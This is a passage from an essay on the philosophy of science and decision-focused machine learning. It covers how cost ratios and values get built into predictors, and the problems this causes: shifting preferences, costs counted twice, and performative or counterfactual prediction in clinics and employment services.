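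Values can also influence which kinds of model researchers consider good. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) examine the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They argue that its success in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest encouraged researchers to compare models when data and computing power are plentiful, the conditions in which deep learning does best. In their view, judging models this way favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy and environmental sustainability.

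Their argument is about a whole discipline, and it doesn't show that any particular forecast favours one user over another. But it does complicate the advice to keep costs out of the predictions by using a more flexible model. A clinic that replaces a simple risk formula with a neural network may need far more patient records to train it. The clinic then has to decide whether better predictions are worth the loss of privacy.

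### Caution and wishful thinking

Douglas rejects the value-free ideal but limits how scientists may use values. She distinguishes two roles. In an *indirect* role, values determine how much evidence is enough, as when a scientist demands more tests of a drug because a mistake could kill people. In a *direct* role, a value is itself a reason for the choice, as when a researcher refuses to run a painful experiment, or declares a drug safe because the manufacturer needs the sales. Douglas permits values a direct role in choosing projects and methods, but only an indirect role in judging what the evidence shows.

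Hempel had given the reason for this restriction, which is that a value judgement is not evidence for a hypothesis. Suppose a scientist wants to show that a radiation belt surrounds the earth, and lists as support rocket measurements, established theories and the judgement that it is good to find out the truth. Only the measurements and theories support the hypothesis.

Training on pure decision loss goes beyond the indirect role. In the clinic example, a line that suited a cost ratio of 4 gave group 2 a risk of 25%, when 80% of those patients had the disease. The cost ratio made the size of this error irrelevant as long as the patients got treatment. It wasn't a reason for more caution about doubtful evidence, because the example left no uncertainty about the true risks. Under Douglas's rule, the consequences of error may affect how cautiously a scientist draws a conclusion, but they may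 not excuse a conclusion that the evidence plainly contradicts.

But this isn't wishful thinking. A manufacturer who calls a drug safe to increase sales benefits from the claim whether or not it is true. Decision loss, however, depends on what happens to the patients, and a missed case adds the same loss even if the forecast was reassuring, so training does not favor pleasant forecasts. The 25% is wrong because the loss did not require it to be right. The costs fit Douglas's description of a direct role no better than they fit her description of an indirect one.

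Some ways of building in costs stay within her limits. One test is whether the costs would still affect the model's predictions if the model were flexible enough and the data unlimited. They would not with the smooth weight curves of Buja and colleagues, or with SPO+ under the conditions that Elmachtoub and Grigas set, but they still could with pure decision loss.

How serious this is depends on how people read the output. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who thought that what people call accepting a hypothesis is really choosing an action. If the clinic uses the 25% only as an instruction to treat, it is a good instruction, and Douglas's rule about judging evidence hardly applies. The problem arises when the clinic labels the number "risk of disease" and a patient reads it.

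Ratti (2026) argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that scientists have more control over a tool the better it meets two conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the tool responds to the standards of the scientists' discipline. The second, *tracing*, is that scientists can explain in the terms of their discipline how the tool reached its result. Ratti's example is a neural network that classifies a scan as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image. The network may often be correct, but it does not respond to medical evidence.

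Ratti doesn't discuss decision-focused learning, but a decision-trained predictor can easily meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. The clinic's line is a short formula, so a statistician could trace every step that produced it. The line still fails the tracking condition if the clinic expects a quarter of the patients with a predicted risk of 25% to be ill, but it meets the condition if the clinic expects only correct treatment decisions at a cost ratio of 4. Whether scientists control such a predictor therefore depends partly on which standard they have adopted, and they need to state that standard before other people use the predictor's numbers.

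### Can people hand over their values?

Many recent contributors to this dispute accept that values affect science and ask how to manage them. One proposal is for scientists to disclose their values so that users can adjust the results. Another is for the public to tell scientists which values to use. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that neither proposal can work well, because values do not come in a form that people can simply communicate to others.

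Winsberg returns to the decision theory behind Rudner's and Jeffrey's papers. The relevant values are *utilities*, numerical weights that express how much someone prefers one outcome to another. A scientist told to "protect the environment" or "err on the side of safety" still needs to know how much else to give up for that goal. The list of outcomes is also very long. A faulty belt buckle may embarrass someone in a classroom or kill someone on a mountain, and a full account of the harms would have to cover both.

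Winsberg adds that a choice depends on both beliefs and utilities, and that neither an observer nor the person choosing can fully separate the two. He calls this the *entanglement thesis*. It also affects how he reads Jeffrey, who he argues never thought scientists could become value-free by reporting probabilities. Without a correct logic for drawing conclusions from evidence, recommending a probability is itself a decision.

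Winsberg's main example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. Its developers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per standard drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five wealth groups, so the model could not show money moving from the poorest tenth to the next tenth. Someone especially worried about the very poorest would want ten groups, while someone who cared most about saving lives might prefer five, because the extra detail could distract from the policy's benefits. Winsberg argues that countless such preferences, including how much people care about effects decades away, are relevant even to this one choice of how many groups to use.

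Decision-focused learning looks at first like a counterexample, because a doctor can give a cost ratio of 4 and a programmer can put that number into the training code. The costs and the evidence are hard to separate in the finished predictions, as Winsberg would expect, since many cost ratios could have produced the same line. But the training process, unlike a scientist's intuitions, leaves a record, so anyone with the code and the data can change the 4 to a 1 and retrain the predictor.

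A cost ratio doesn't have to be exact, either. Winsberg imagines a pedestrian asking an expert whether it is safe to cross the road in front of a truck. The expert values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times the benefit of crossing, and the pedestrian values it at 1,269 times. Winsberg notes that the pedestrian cannot work out what the expert would have advised using the pedestrian's values. But both ratios imply crossing only if the risk of being hit is below about 0.08%, so the advice would almost always be the same. Winsberg accepts that advice from someone with similar values is usually trustworthy.

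His argument has more force against attempts to infer values from choices. An observer can infer someone's utilities from a decision only by knowing what that person believed. The inverse reinforcement learning that Jain and colleagues tested for ARMMAN takes the network's predicted probabilities as given. If the network underestimates how much calls help high-risk women, the method may infer too large a reward for helping them to account for the manager's wish to call them. The inferred reward then partly corrects for the prediction error, and would be misleading if reused with a better network.

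The argument also applies to choices that nobody writes down as costs. Modellers can't use a cost ratio to decide whether to count a woman as engaged after 30 seconds or 60, or how many wealth groups to use. Winsberg tentatively suggests that scientists should make such choices together with the people affected. He acknowledges that this would be difficult, because the modellers would have to explain the options and might not be able to do so without relying on their own values. It is also unclear who would prevail if the modellers and the public disagreed.

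## What goes wrong when values change or are counted twice

Even if a programmer correctly builds a chosen cost ratio into a predictor, the predictor can lead to bad decisions later. Its users' values may change, or a user who doesn't know the costs are built in may apply them a second time.

### One model, a new preference

*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that models how cancer patients respond to a drug while giving priority to the drug's effectiveness. Someone then wants to use the model in palliative care, where avoiding side effects may matter more. The disease behaves the same way in both settings, so a single model might seem enough.

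What the hospital has is a *transition model*, which predicts a patient's next state from the current state and the treatment. A planning program uses it to look several steps ahead and choose the treatments with the highest total reward (a cost with the sign reversed). The reward combines two goals:

reward = w × (first goal) + (1 − w) × (second goal)

The weight w is the value judgement. The researchers compared accuracy-trained models, which fit the observed changes as closely as possible, with models trained to produce the best plans at a single value of w. They wanted models clinicians could inspect, so they kept all of them too simple to represent the truth.

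The first test, which is unrelated to medicine, uses a simulated agent that can step in either of two directions. Each step in the first direction moves it 1.5 units, and each step in the second moves it 5 units. Under the first goal, the agent's reward is 5 per step while it is within 2.5 units of the start in the first direction, and −1 beyond that. Under the second goal, the reward increases as the agent goes further in the second direction, up to 13 units, and is −201 beyond that. The model can have only one step length for both directions, so it must be wrong about at least one.

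At w = 1 only the first goal counts, and decision-focused training gives a step length of about 1.5. That length is useless for the second direction. The model predicts that eight steps that way would take the agent to 12, safely short of the edge, but the third step actually takes it to 15.

The researchers tested the models at values of w from 0.8 to 1. Even this small change matters, because at w = 0.8 each step past the edge loses about 40 (0.2 × 201), while staying near the start in the first direction gains only 4 (0.8 × 5). The decision-trained model did much worse as w moved away from 1. The accuracy-trained model, with a step length of 3.25, handled the change better. A model with two step lengths would have avoided the problem.

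### Training over a range of preferences

Sharma and colleagues' solution, robust decision-focused learning, is to train one model for many values of w. Someone chooses the lowest and highest values of w the model should support, and the training program takes evenly spaced values between them. For each value, it plans with the current model and measures the plan's reward in a simulator. It then adjusts the model to raise the average reward while keeping the reward at the original w above a chosen minimum.

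This can work because many different models may be equally good at the original w, like the clinic's lines that all suited a cost ratio of 4. In the stepping task, for example, a step length of 5 is correct for the second direction and merely too cautious for the first, where it implies that one step would take the agent out of the good zone when it really takes two. Across the whole range of w, the robust model did nearly as well as any model with a single step length could, and it lost almost nothing at w = 1.

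### Chemotherapy and intensive care

The second test uses a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours treated with the drug temozolomide. At each step the planner decides whether to give a dose. The first goal is to shrink the tumour, and the second is to keep the drug concentration low, which stands in for avoiding side effects. The simulator's equations are nonlinear, but the learned models are linear. The researchers trained the decision-focused model at w = 0.75 and tested values of w from 0.5 to 1.

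The table gives each model's error in predicting the drug concentration (the square root of the average squared error) and some of the numbers it uses to predict the next concentration:

| | Accuracy-trained | Decision-trained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Effect of current concentration | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Effect of a dose | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
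| Effect of time | 0 | −0.10 | +0.13 |

The accuracy-trained model correctly makes the next concentration depend only on the current concentration and the dose. The decision-trained model's error is about 28 times as large. It wrongly includes an effect of time, predicting that the concentration will fall as treatment goes on, whatever the doses. It also underestimates how much of the drug remains and how much a dose adds. A planner that relies on these predictions underestimates the side effects of further doses, and Sharma and colleagues found that it dosed more aggressively.

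This worsened results most for patients who tolerate side effects poorly. When treatment was limited to 4 to 6 doses, the decision-trained model's plans shrank tumours by about 20%, compared with about 35% for the robust model's plans. For patients who could tolerate many doses, both models' plans shrank tumours by about 50%.

The robust model describes the drug better only in some respects. It also has a spurious effect of time, in the opposite direction, and its error in concentration is 12 times that of the accuracy-trained model. It overestimates the concentration late in treatment, which makes the planner hold back doses when side effects matter. Neither model is suitable for estimating how much of the drug is in a patient's blood.

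The accuracy-trained model also produced poor plans, and its predictions were much better than the decision-trained model's for only some quantities. For two of the three kinds of tumour tissue in the simulator, its errors were not much lower, at 6.8 and 5.2 compared with 7.5 and 5.9.

The third test used real records from 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The first goal combined blood pressure and kidney function, and the second combined oxygen levels and consciousness. The planner could choose fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both or neither. None of the models included the patient's earlier history, although in these records it affects what happens next.

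The decision-trained model was trained only for the first goal, and it did much worse as the second goal gained weight. The accuracy-trained model was less sensitive to the change but did poorly overall, and the robust model did best. For comatose patients, whom the researchers represented with w = 0.25, even the decision-trained model did better than the accuracy-trained one, so a model trained on the wrong values can still do better than one trained for accuracy. The researchers estimated all these results from past treatment, giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the plan, so the results are weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

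### What the theorem guarantees

Sharma and colleagues also prove a theorem about the gap between the highest total reward that is really achievable and the total that the learned model predicts. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, and let r be the largest possible reward per step. At the preference used for training, the gap is at most

ε/(1 − γ)

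where ε is the model's largest one-step error in valuing states and actions at that preference. At any other preference, the theorem limits the decision-trained model's gap only to

γr/(1 − γ)²

The first bound shrinks as training reduces ε, but training doesn't change the second. The robust model has a bound of the first form at every preference in its range, with ε measured at that preference.

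The second bound is very loose. If γ is 0.9 and r is 1, it allows a gap of 90. But discounted rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the gap can't exceed 10 even without the theorem. Whenever γ is above 0.5, the bound adds nothing to what is already obvious. Its proof also doesn't use the fact that the model is decision-trained, so the same bound applies to an accuracy-trained model.

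An upper bound of this kind shows that a model trained at one preference has no guarantee at another. Only the experiments provide evidence that the model will do badly there. In a simulated problem with 20 states, a model trained at w = 0.2 had an actual gap larger than the robust model's guaranteed maximum only when w was above 0.8.

### Choosing the range

Someone still has to choose the range of trade-offs for the robust method. Sharma and colleagues argue that a medical expert will know which trade-offs are common, and that giving the ends of a range is easier than saying how likely each preference is. This seems reasonable, but in their cancer test the weight on tumour reduction never fell below the weight on side effects. A palliative patient who cares more about side effects could easily fall outside that range, even though palliative care was one of the reasons for the method.

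Averaging over the range of preferences involves another value judgement, because it lets good results for most preferences make up for bad results at one end. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 at three preferences, and another scores 0.68 at all three. The first has the higher average (0.70), but the second is much better for the worst-off user. A planner could protect that user by optimising for the worst case instead of the average.

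*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses this worst-case approach for hospital operations. Language models generate the weights on different goals, and the researchers turn the variation in those weights into a range. Nobody has to specify the range by hand, but the result then depends on whether the models' weights resemble those of the people affected.

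### When the constraints change

A change in values alters how good the outcomes are, while a change in constraints alters which decisions are available. A delivery firm that replaces its van with a smaller one faces new constraints, but its values may be the same. In 2026, Lee, Jin and Lee tested constraint changes on the path and packing problems where decision-focused learning had done well. They trained each predictor under one set of constraints and tested it under another, without changing how the true costs arose.

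In the path problem, Lee, Jin and Lee trained on journeys from the top left of a grid to the bottom right, then tested on journeys from the bottom left to the top right. In the packing problem, they trained with room for half the total weight of the items, then tested with room for 30% or 90% of it. The table gives normalised regret at degree 8, where a linear predictor fits worst. The last column is for their own decision-focused method, based on their projection theorem.

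| Test | Squared error | SPO+ | Projection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, original journey | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Path, new journey | 14.0% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| Packing, 50% capacity (original) | 2.29% | 0.76% | 0.44% |
| Packing, 30% capacity | 4.25% | 1.98% | 1.63% |
| Packing, 90% capacity | 2.73% | 3.07% | 1.23% |

For paths, the ranking reversed. The accuracy-trained predictor did about as well as before, but SPO+'s regret rose from less than a third of that predictor's to about three times as much. Lee, Jin and Lee suggest that the older decision-focused methods had memorised good routes instead of learning the cost of each road.

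Prediction errors that are harmless on one journey can matter on another. Suppose a city block has corners A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and a predictor adds 10 minutes to the road between A and B and subtracts 10 from the road between B and D. On a journey from A to D, the two errors cancel on the route through B, and the route through C has no error, so the driver chooses correctly. On a journey from C to B, the route through A looks 10 minutes slower than it is, and the route through D looks 10 minutes faster. Training on only the first journey would never correct these errors.

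The results for packing are less clear. When capacity fell to 30%, the accuracy-trained predictor's regret rose by 1.97 percentage points, more than with SPO+ (1.21) or the projection method (1.19). Lee, Jin and Lee think this is because packing depends on ranking the items, which decision-focused methods learn better. But the accuracy-trained predictor's regret rose proportionally less, by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.6 for SPO+ and 3.7 for the projection method. SPO+ and the projection method therefore lost some of their relative advantage, though they still made better decisions. Another decision-focused method's regret rose from 1.35% to 7.20%. At 90% capacity, SPO+ did slightly worse than squared error.

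In a third test, the researchers trained portfolio forecasts under a ban on short selling (betting that a share will fall), then lifted the ban. The forecasts trained for accuracy had the highest regret under the ban and the lowest after it was lifted.

These tests provide only indirect evidence about changing values, but changing a constraint can have a similar effect. If a van can carry less, an item needs a higher value per kilogram to be included. The same would happen if the van's capacity stayed the same but its owner became more concerned about weight. In both cases the cut-off moves, and the predictor has to be accurate about items that may have been clear choices during training. Constraints can also express values directly, as when a fund bans short selling because its clients disapprove of it.

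### Objectives that keep changing

A predictor that continues to learn might keep up with such changes. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025), the learner predicts the costs in each round, chooses the decision with the lowest predicted cost, then receives the true costs and updates the predictor. The relation between features and costs may differ in every round.

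The paper gives two algorithms, each with a guarantee. The first guarantee compares the learner's average loss with that of the best single predictor for all T rounds. Apart from the error of an imperfect optimiser, the guaranteed gap shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The second guarantee compares the learner with a benchmark that can change every round. The guaranteed gap then scales as ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4), where P is the total distance that near-best settings of the predictor move from round to round. This guarantee improves with time if those settings soon settle down, but not if they keep jumping, because P then grows as fast as T.

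Simulations with 5,000 rounds used a linear predictor to choose the lowest-cost item when the true costs were highly nonlinear. Both algorithms incurred lower costs than online versions of squared-error training and SPO+, but had larger prediction errors.

In this work, the true cost of each option changes, and that cost is a fact to be predicted, not a value judgement. The method could also follow a change in values if someone revealed their new costs after each decision, but the update would come too late for the decision just made. It would poorly suit a clinic whose patients have very different cost ratios, because the best predictor could change sharply with every patient.

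### Counting the same costs twice

A predictor can also mislead a user whose values are exactly those used to train it. This can happen with *cost-weighted training*, a simpler method related to decision-focused learning. It multiplies the loss for one kind of error by that error's relative cost, which builds costs into the predictor without running a solver or choosing a decision during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes such weighting as common practice in high-stakes prediction.

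Suppose an engineer trains a predictor with log loss and gives missed cases a weight of k. For patients with a true risk of p, a score of s has an average loss of

−kp ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This is lowest when kp/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which gives

s = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

If k is 4, the best score is therefore 4p/(4p + 1 − p), not p. The score's odds are four times the true odds, p/(1 − p). Even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would give this score.

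Now suppose a doctor reads the score as a risk. The doctor also has a cost ratio of 4, and so treats anyone with a score above 0.2:

| True risk | Score | Best decision at k = 4 | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.11 | do not treat | do not treat |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | do not treat | treat |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | do not treat | treat |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | treat | treat |

A score of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, but the engineer's ratio has already multiplied the odds by 4, so the true odds are 1 to 16 and the true risk is 1/17, or about 6%. The doctor treats everyone above that risk, which would be right for a cost ratio of 16, the product of the engineer's 4 and the doctor's 4. In the clinic with three groups, the doctor would mistakenly treat the groups with risks of 0.10 and 0.15, at an average regret of 0.50 and 0.25 per patient, respectively. The correct threshold for this score is 0.5.

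Decision-focused learning in the strict sense does not cause this mistake. Training at k = 4 applies a threshold of 0.2 to the prediction, so a doctor who applies the same threshold is using the prediction as intended.

A similar distortion can happen without anyone choosing a cost ratio. When a disease is rare, researchers often rebalance the training data so that half the patients have it, which has much the same effect as giving those patients extra weight. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tried this on records of women with ovarian tumours in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). Their training set had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, so balancing it amounts to giving the malignant ones a weight of about 4.2. The models overestimated the odds of cancer by an average factor of 3.7 to 4.5, depending on the method.

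Rebalancing made the models no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 19% on a model trained with the original data caught a similar share of cancers to rebalancing, with a similar share of false alarms. Rebalancing also inflated the predicted risks, which could lead to overtreatment. At referral thresholds of 30% or more, using the rebalanced models to choose women for specialist treatment would have been worse than referring nobody, given how those thresholds weigh missed cancers against unnecessary referrals.

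### Labels, recalibration and retraining

The cheapest remedy is an accurate label. A clinic could call the number a "treatment score", record that it includes a cost ratio of 4, and tell doctors to treat above 0.5. If the model is flexible enough, anyone who knows k can also recover the risk from the score:

p = s/(s + k(1 − s))

A score of 0.5 then becomes a risk of 0.2. No such formula exists for a predictor trained only on decision loss, because many different outputs lead to the same decisions. Its label can only include the decision and costs it is for, and a warning not to read the number as a risk.

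*Recalibration* adjusts the scores to match how often the outcome occurs. In simulations, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues almost completely removed the average overestimate by adding the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction. *Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk*, a study of nasal allergy flare-ups in children, also recalibrated a weighted model's outputs before judging their clinical usefulness.

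Recalibration cannot restore distinctions that the predictor has lost. In the three-group clinic, the line −0.30 + 0.30x gives risks of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.30 after clipping, and leads to the right decisions at k = 4. Recalibration corrects the last figure to 0.80, but can only give the first two groups their shared average of 0.125. A doctor with a cost ratio of 8 has a threshold of 0.11 and would treat both groups, although the first group's true risk is only 0.10. The cancer simulator has no single score to recalibrate, because the planner feeds each prediction back into the model to make the next one.

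Recalibration can also put value judgements back into a risk score. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* tests a method that gives extra weight to patients whose risks are near a chosen treatment threshold. In its simulations, the threshold is 30% and the important range is 25% to 35%. The recalibrated score could be useful to a doctor with that threshold, but someone with a threshold of 5% would again be relying on a number adjusted for another person's decision.

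Retraining with the new costs is the most direct response to a lasting change in values. It can restore distinctions that recalibration cannot, but it requires suitable data and someone with the authority and expertise to do it. Retraining isn't possible in the setting Sharma and colleagues study because the accurate simulator is no longer available once the model is in use.

Training can instead leave out how much each error matters, as Elkan recommended in 2001. Autor and colleagues tested this with large neural networks that classified chest X-rays and everyday images, in most cases giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. They compared weighted training with ordinary training followed by a correction for the weights. The second method had a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, even when the loss was weighted. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and ranged from 1.4% to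 27% overall. The final classifications improved less, and in two comparisons they did not improve.

They say that heavy weights flatten the scores. With a weight of 99, a true risk of 10% becomes a score of 0.92 and a true risk of 50% becomes 0.99, so over much of the range, learning to tell patients apart reduces the loss very little. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from cost-weighted training on real data, although it clearly helped on an artificial data set. SPO+ made large gains on the path problem, but it used a linear predictor. With a flexible model, a clinic may be able to keep the costs adjustable without making its decisions worse.

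## Whether people who disagree about values can use the same prediction

When one user's values change, that user needs only a new decision threshold, provided the predictor gives accurate risks. People with different values who must agree on one decision also need to know what each other's proposals would lead to. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) argues that decision-focused learning can serve each of these people separately and still be useless for settling their dispute. The paper is about social goods, such as hospital beds and places in training programmes, that officials allocate using predictions.

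They propose two standards. A prediction is *decision-supportive* for a person if it lets them accurately evaluate the available options by their own goals and values. It is *discourse-supportive* for a group if it lets each member do this by the other members' goals and values as well as their own.

### Two lists of a hundred workers

The main example is a public employment service with only a hundred places in a training programme. Some policymakers, the hawks, want the places to go to the people who would gain most, while others, the doves, want them to go to the people who would be worst off without training. Each side writes its goal as a formula and trains a system on it, which produces a list of the hundred people who best fit that goal. The two sides then have to choose one list or find a compromise.

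Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose there are three groups of a hundred workers:

| Group | Risk of long-term unemployment without training | Risk with training | Cases prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| B | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| C | 75% | 57% | 18 |

The hawks' list is group A and the doves' list is group B. Group C would be a good compromise, since its members are almost as badly off as group B and would gain almost as much as group A. But nobody from group C is on either list, so the policymakers would not find this compromise by comparing the lists.

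Suppose that training would reduce group B's risk to 61% instead of 78%. If the hawks then accepted the doves' list, training would prevent only one fewer case. But both lists would be the same as before, so the hawks could not know that their dispute with the doves had almost disappeared.

The scores behind the lists may not help either. Zezulka and Genin expect decision-focused learning to exaggerate the gap between people above the cut-off and people below it, so the hawks can't tell whether the hundredth person would gain much more than the five-hundredth. This criticism applies more to pure decision loss than to a surrogate such as SPO+.

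Genin and Zezulka add, in their lecture slides on the same argument, *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, that gradient-based training favours goals with a smooth loss. Engineers may therefore replace the goal that policymakers chose with one that is easier to train on.

### Harry, Doris and Wallace

Policymakers rarely settle every case in advance, so two caseworkers can have the same dispute. In Zezulka and Genin's example, Harry the hawk and Doris the dove disagree about whether to send a worker called Wallace for training. Harry thinks Wallace won't find a job whatever they do, and points out that he isn't on the list of best responders. Doris thinks Wallace could find good work with some help, and points out that he is on the list of neediest people.

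Both are right about the lists, but this doesn't settle their disagreement. If Wallace belongs to group B, training might reduce his risk from 80% to 78%, which would support Harry, or to 61%, which would support Doris. In the second case, he could narrowly miss the hawks' list and still gain almost as much as the people on it.

Zezulka and Genin also think caseworkers improve their judgement by arguing about hard cases. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble indifferent officials, and that using them can make the moral attitudes within an agency too uniform. The legal scholar McCann worries that an algorithm can reduce the discretion of the people around it, but doesn't think the algorithm itself exercises discretion. On either view, a caseworker who gets only a list of names has less to reason about.

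Zezulka and Genin count the doves' list as decision-supportive for Doris because it serves her goal. This seems generous, because their definition requires a prediction to help her evaluate her options, and a bare list arguably neither does that nor shows her the consequences of acting on it. They say themselves that even the doves couldn't reliably work out those consequences.

### Why accurate forecasts also mislead

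A predictor trained for accuracy can also mislead, as Zezulka and Genin's second example shows. A 1997 study in Pittsburgh examined models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors were to use such predictions to decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had started sending low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made their risk low.

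Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home, and that hospitals admit 95% of them. The accurate forecast is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

This forecast is perfectly calibrated, and neither a more flexible model nor more data would change it. But it gives the risk when doctors act as they usually do, and a doctor making a decision needs the risk under each option. The earlier threshold formula avoided this problem because it used the chance that a patient already has a disease, which the doctor's decision doesn't affect.

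Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction*, note that such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give the example of school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong.

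Predictions can continue to look good even when using them causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, which excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, the ones that respond best to radiotherapy. If six-month survival for these patients is 40% with treatment and 20% without, the policy halves their survival. If survival for patients with slow-growing tumours is 70% either way, the gap between the two groups grows from 30 to 50 percentage points, so the model separates them better than before.

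A calibration check would detect a change here, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But a policy that improved survival would also make the model poorly calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes and is useless for their decisions. Checking whether predictions remain accurate is therefore a poor way to find out whether they help.

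One could instead adjust forecasts until they come true. Suppose doctors admit no patients with asthma if the forecast risk is 5%, all of them if it is 25%, and a proportional share in between. A forecast of 15% then leads them to admit half, and 15% of the patients die. The forecast is correct, but three times as many patients die as would have if the doctors had admitted everyone. Zezulka and Genin reject this approach because forecasts are meant to help doctors choose, and adjusting them this way makes them more accurate but leaves patients worse off.

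### Predicting both outcomes

Their own solution is *counterfactual prediction*, which means estimating what would happen under each option, including the options that nobody ends up taking. For a patient with asthma, the model would report a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 25% risk at home. The doctor can then apply a value judgement. If a death is k times as bad as a hospital stay, admission has the lower expected cost when

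risk at home − risk in hospital > 1/k

Admission would lower this patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, so anyone who considers a death more than five times as bad as a hospital stay should choose it. For a patient whose risk would be 10% at home and 8% in hospital, only someone who considers a death more than 50 times as bad as a hospital stay should choose admission.

Counterfactual predictions would also help Harry and Doris. "Wallace is at high risk" could mean that he will stay unemployed unless they help him, or that he will stay unemployed whatever they do, and each caseworker may choose the interpretation that suits them. If both know that his risk is 80% without training and 61% with it, Doris can argue that even a hawk should give him a place. If his risk with training is 78%, she knows that her hawkish colleagues will be hard to persuade.

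Zezulka and Genin support this proposal with a simulation from their earlier paper, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024), which used Swiss records of 64,296 people who had registered as unemployed. They trained their models on half of these people and used the other half to compare two ways of filling the available programmes. A Belgian-style rule gave priority to the people at highest risk, while an Austrian-style rule gave priority to those at middling risk, on the theory that training is wasted on people at either extreme.

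When each person in turn got the most effective programme with space left, the estimated rate of long-term unemployment was 38.6% under both rules. The rate for women was 3.2 percentage points higher than the rate for men under the Belgian-style rule and 3.4 higher under the Austrian-style rule, compared with 3.9 in the original records. Putting the neediest first therefore did not raise overall long-term unemployment, and Zezulka and Genin conclude that hawks and doves could have agreed to do so.

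This finding is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the two lists. The Austrian-style rule favours people with middling risks, who are not necessarily the people who would gain most. Prioritising those who would gain most might have prevented more unemployment, in which case the hawks would still have had something to lose. The simulation also used the same estimates to choose people's programmes and to calculate the results. This tends to make targeted training look better than it is, because the programme that looks best for someone is often one whose effect the model has overestimated.

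### Guarding against errors before the policy is settled

Zezulka and Genin's first objection to the argument from inductive risk is that nobody can tell which mistake would be worse until the policy is chosen. They consider a woman who can't move for work because she cares for her family. Overestimating her risk could deny her a training place if the service decides to withhold training from the people at highest risk, but if it decides to put those people first, underestimating her risk could deny her a place. Jeffrey made a similar point about the vaccine, but here the policymakers may be waiting for the predictions before they decide.

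Adjusting the predictions would also influence the debate they are supposed to inform, because raising or lowering the predicted risks for certain groups makes some policies look better than others. Zezulka and Genin think this comes close to letting experts steer a democratic decision, though they accept that publishing several models and the values behind each might help.

Such steering can also backfire. In a hypothetical scenario, modellers know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk, so they label more women as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice that the figures have shifted and suspect that the reported risks are too low. They start reserving places for people with low reported risks, who are more often men.

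Guarding against errors does not help when a prediction is accurate but harmful. The 15% forecast for patients with asthma was accurate, so the harm that errors cause is no reason to change it.

Only some of these objections apply to decision-focused learning. Its loss counts deaths whether or not the forecast was right, so it takes account of the harm from an accurate forecast. It also doesn't have to be secretive, since Zezulka and Genin accept that it openly recommends decisions. But training can't start until someone has chosen the costs, so the objection about undecided policy applies fully until policymakers agree on a goal, and again if they reconsider it.

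### Assumptions that are hard to check

Counterfactual predictions are harder to check against outcomes than forecasts are. Wallace will either get training or not, so nobody will observe his outcome both with and without it.

Researchers who use ordinary records also have to assume that the records include everything that affected both who got training and who found work. If caseworkers tended to choose motivated people and the records didn't include motivation, training would look more effective than it is, and collecting more of the same records would not reveal the mistake. In the Swiss study, Zezulka and Genin call this assumption "rather strong", even though their records included caseworkers' assessments of people's prospects.

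They also assume that a programme stays equally effective when different people attend it. This would be false if trained workers merely took jobs that other applicants would have got. In medicine, they assume that the prediction doesn't change how well a treatment works, as it might if doctors became complacent about a patient expected to do well.

In the pneumonia case, if hospitals admit nearly every patient with asthma, their records contain very little evidence about how such patients would do at home. A randomised trial would provide that evidence, but it would require sending some of these patients home.

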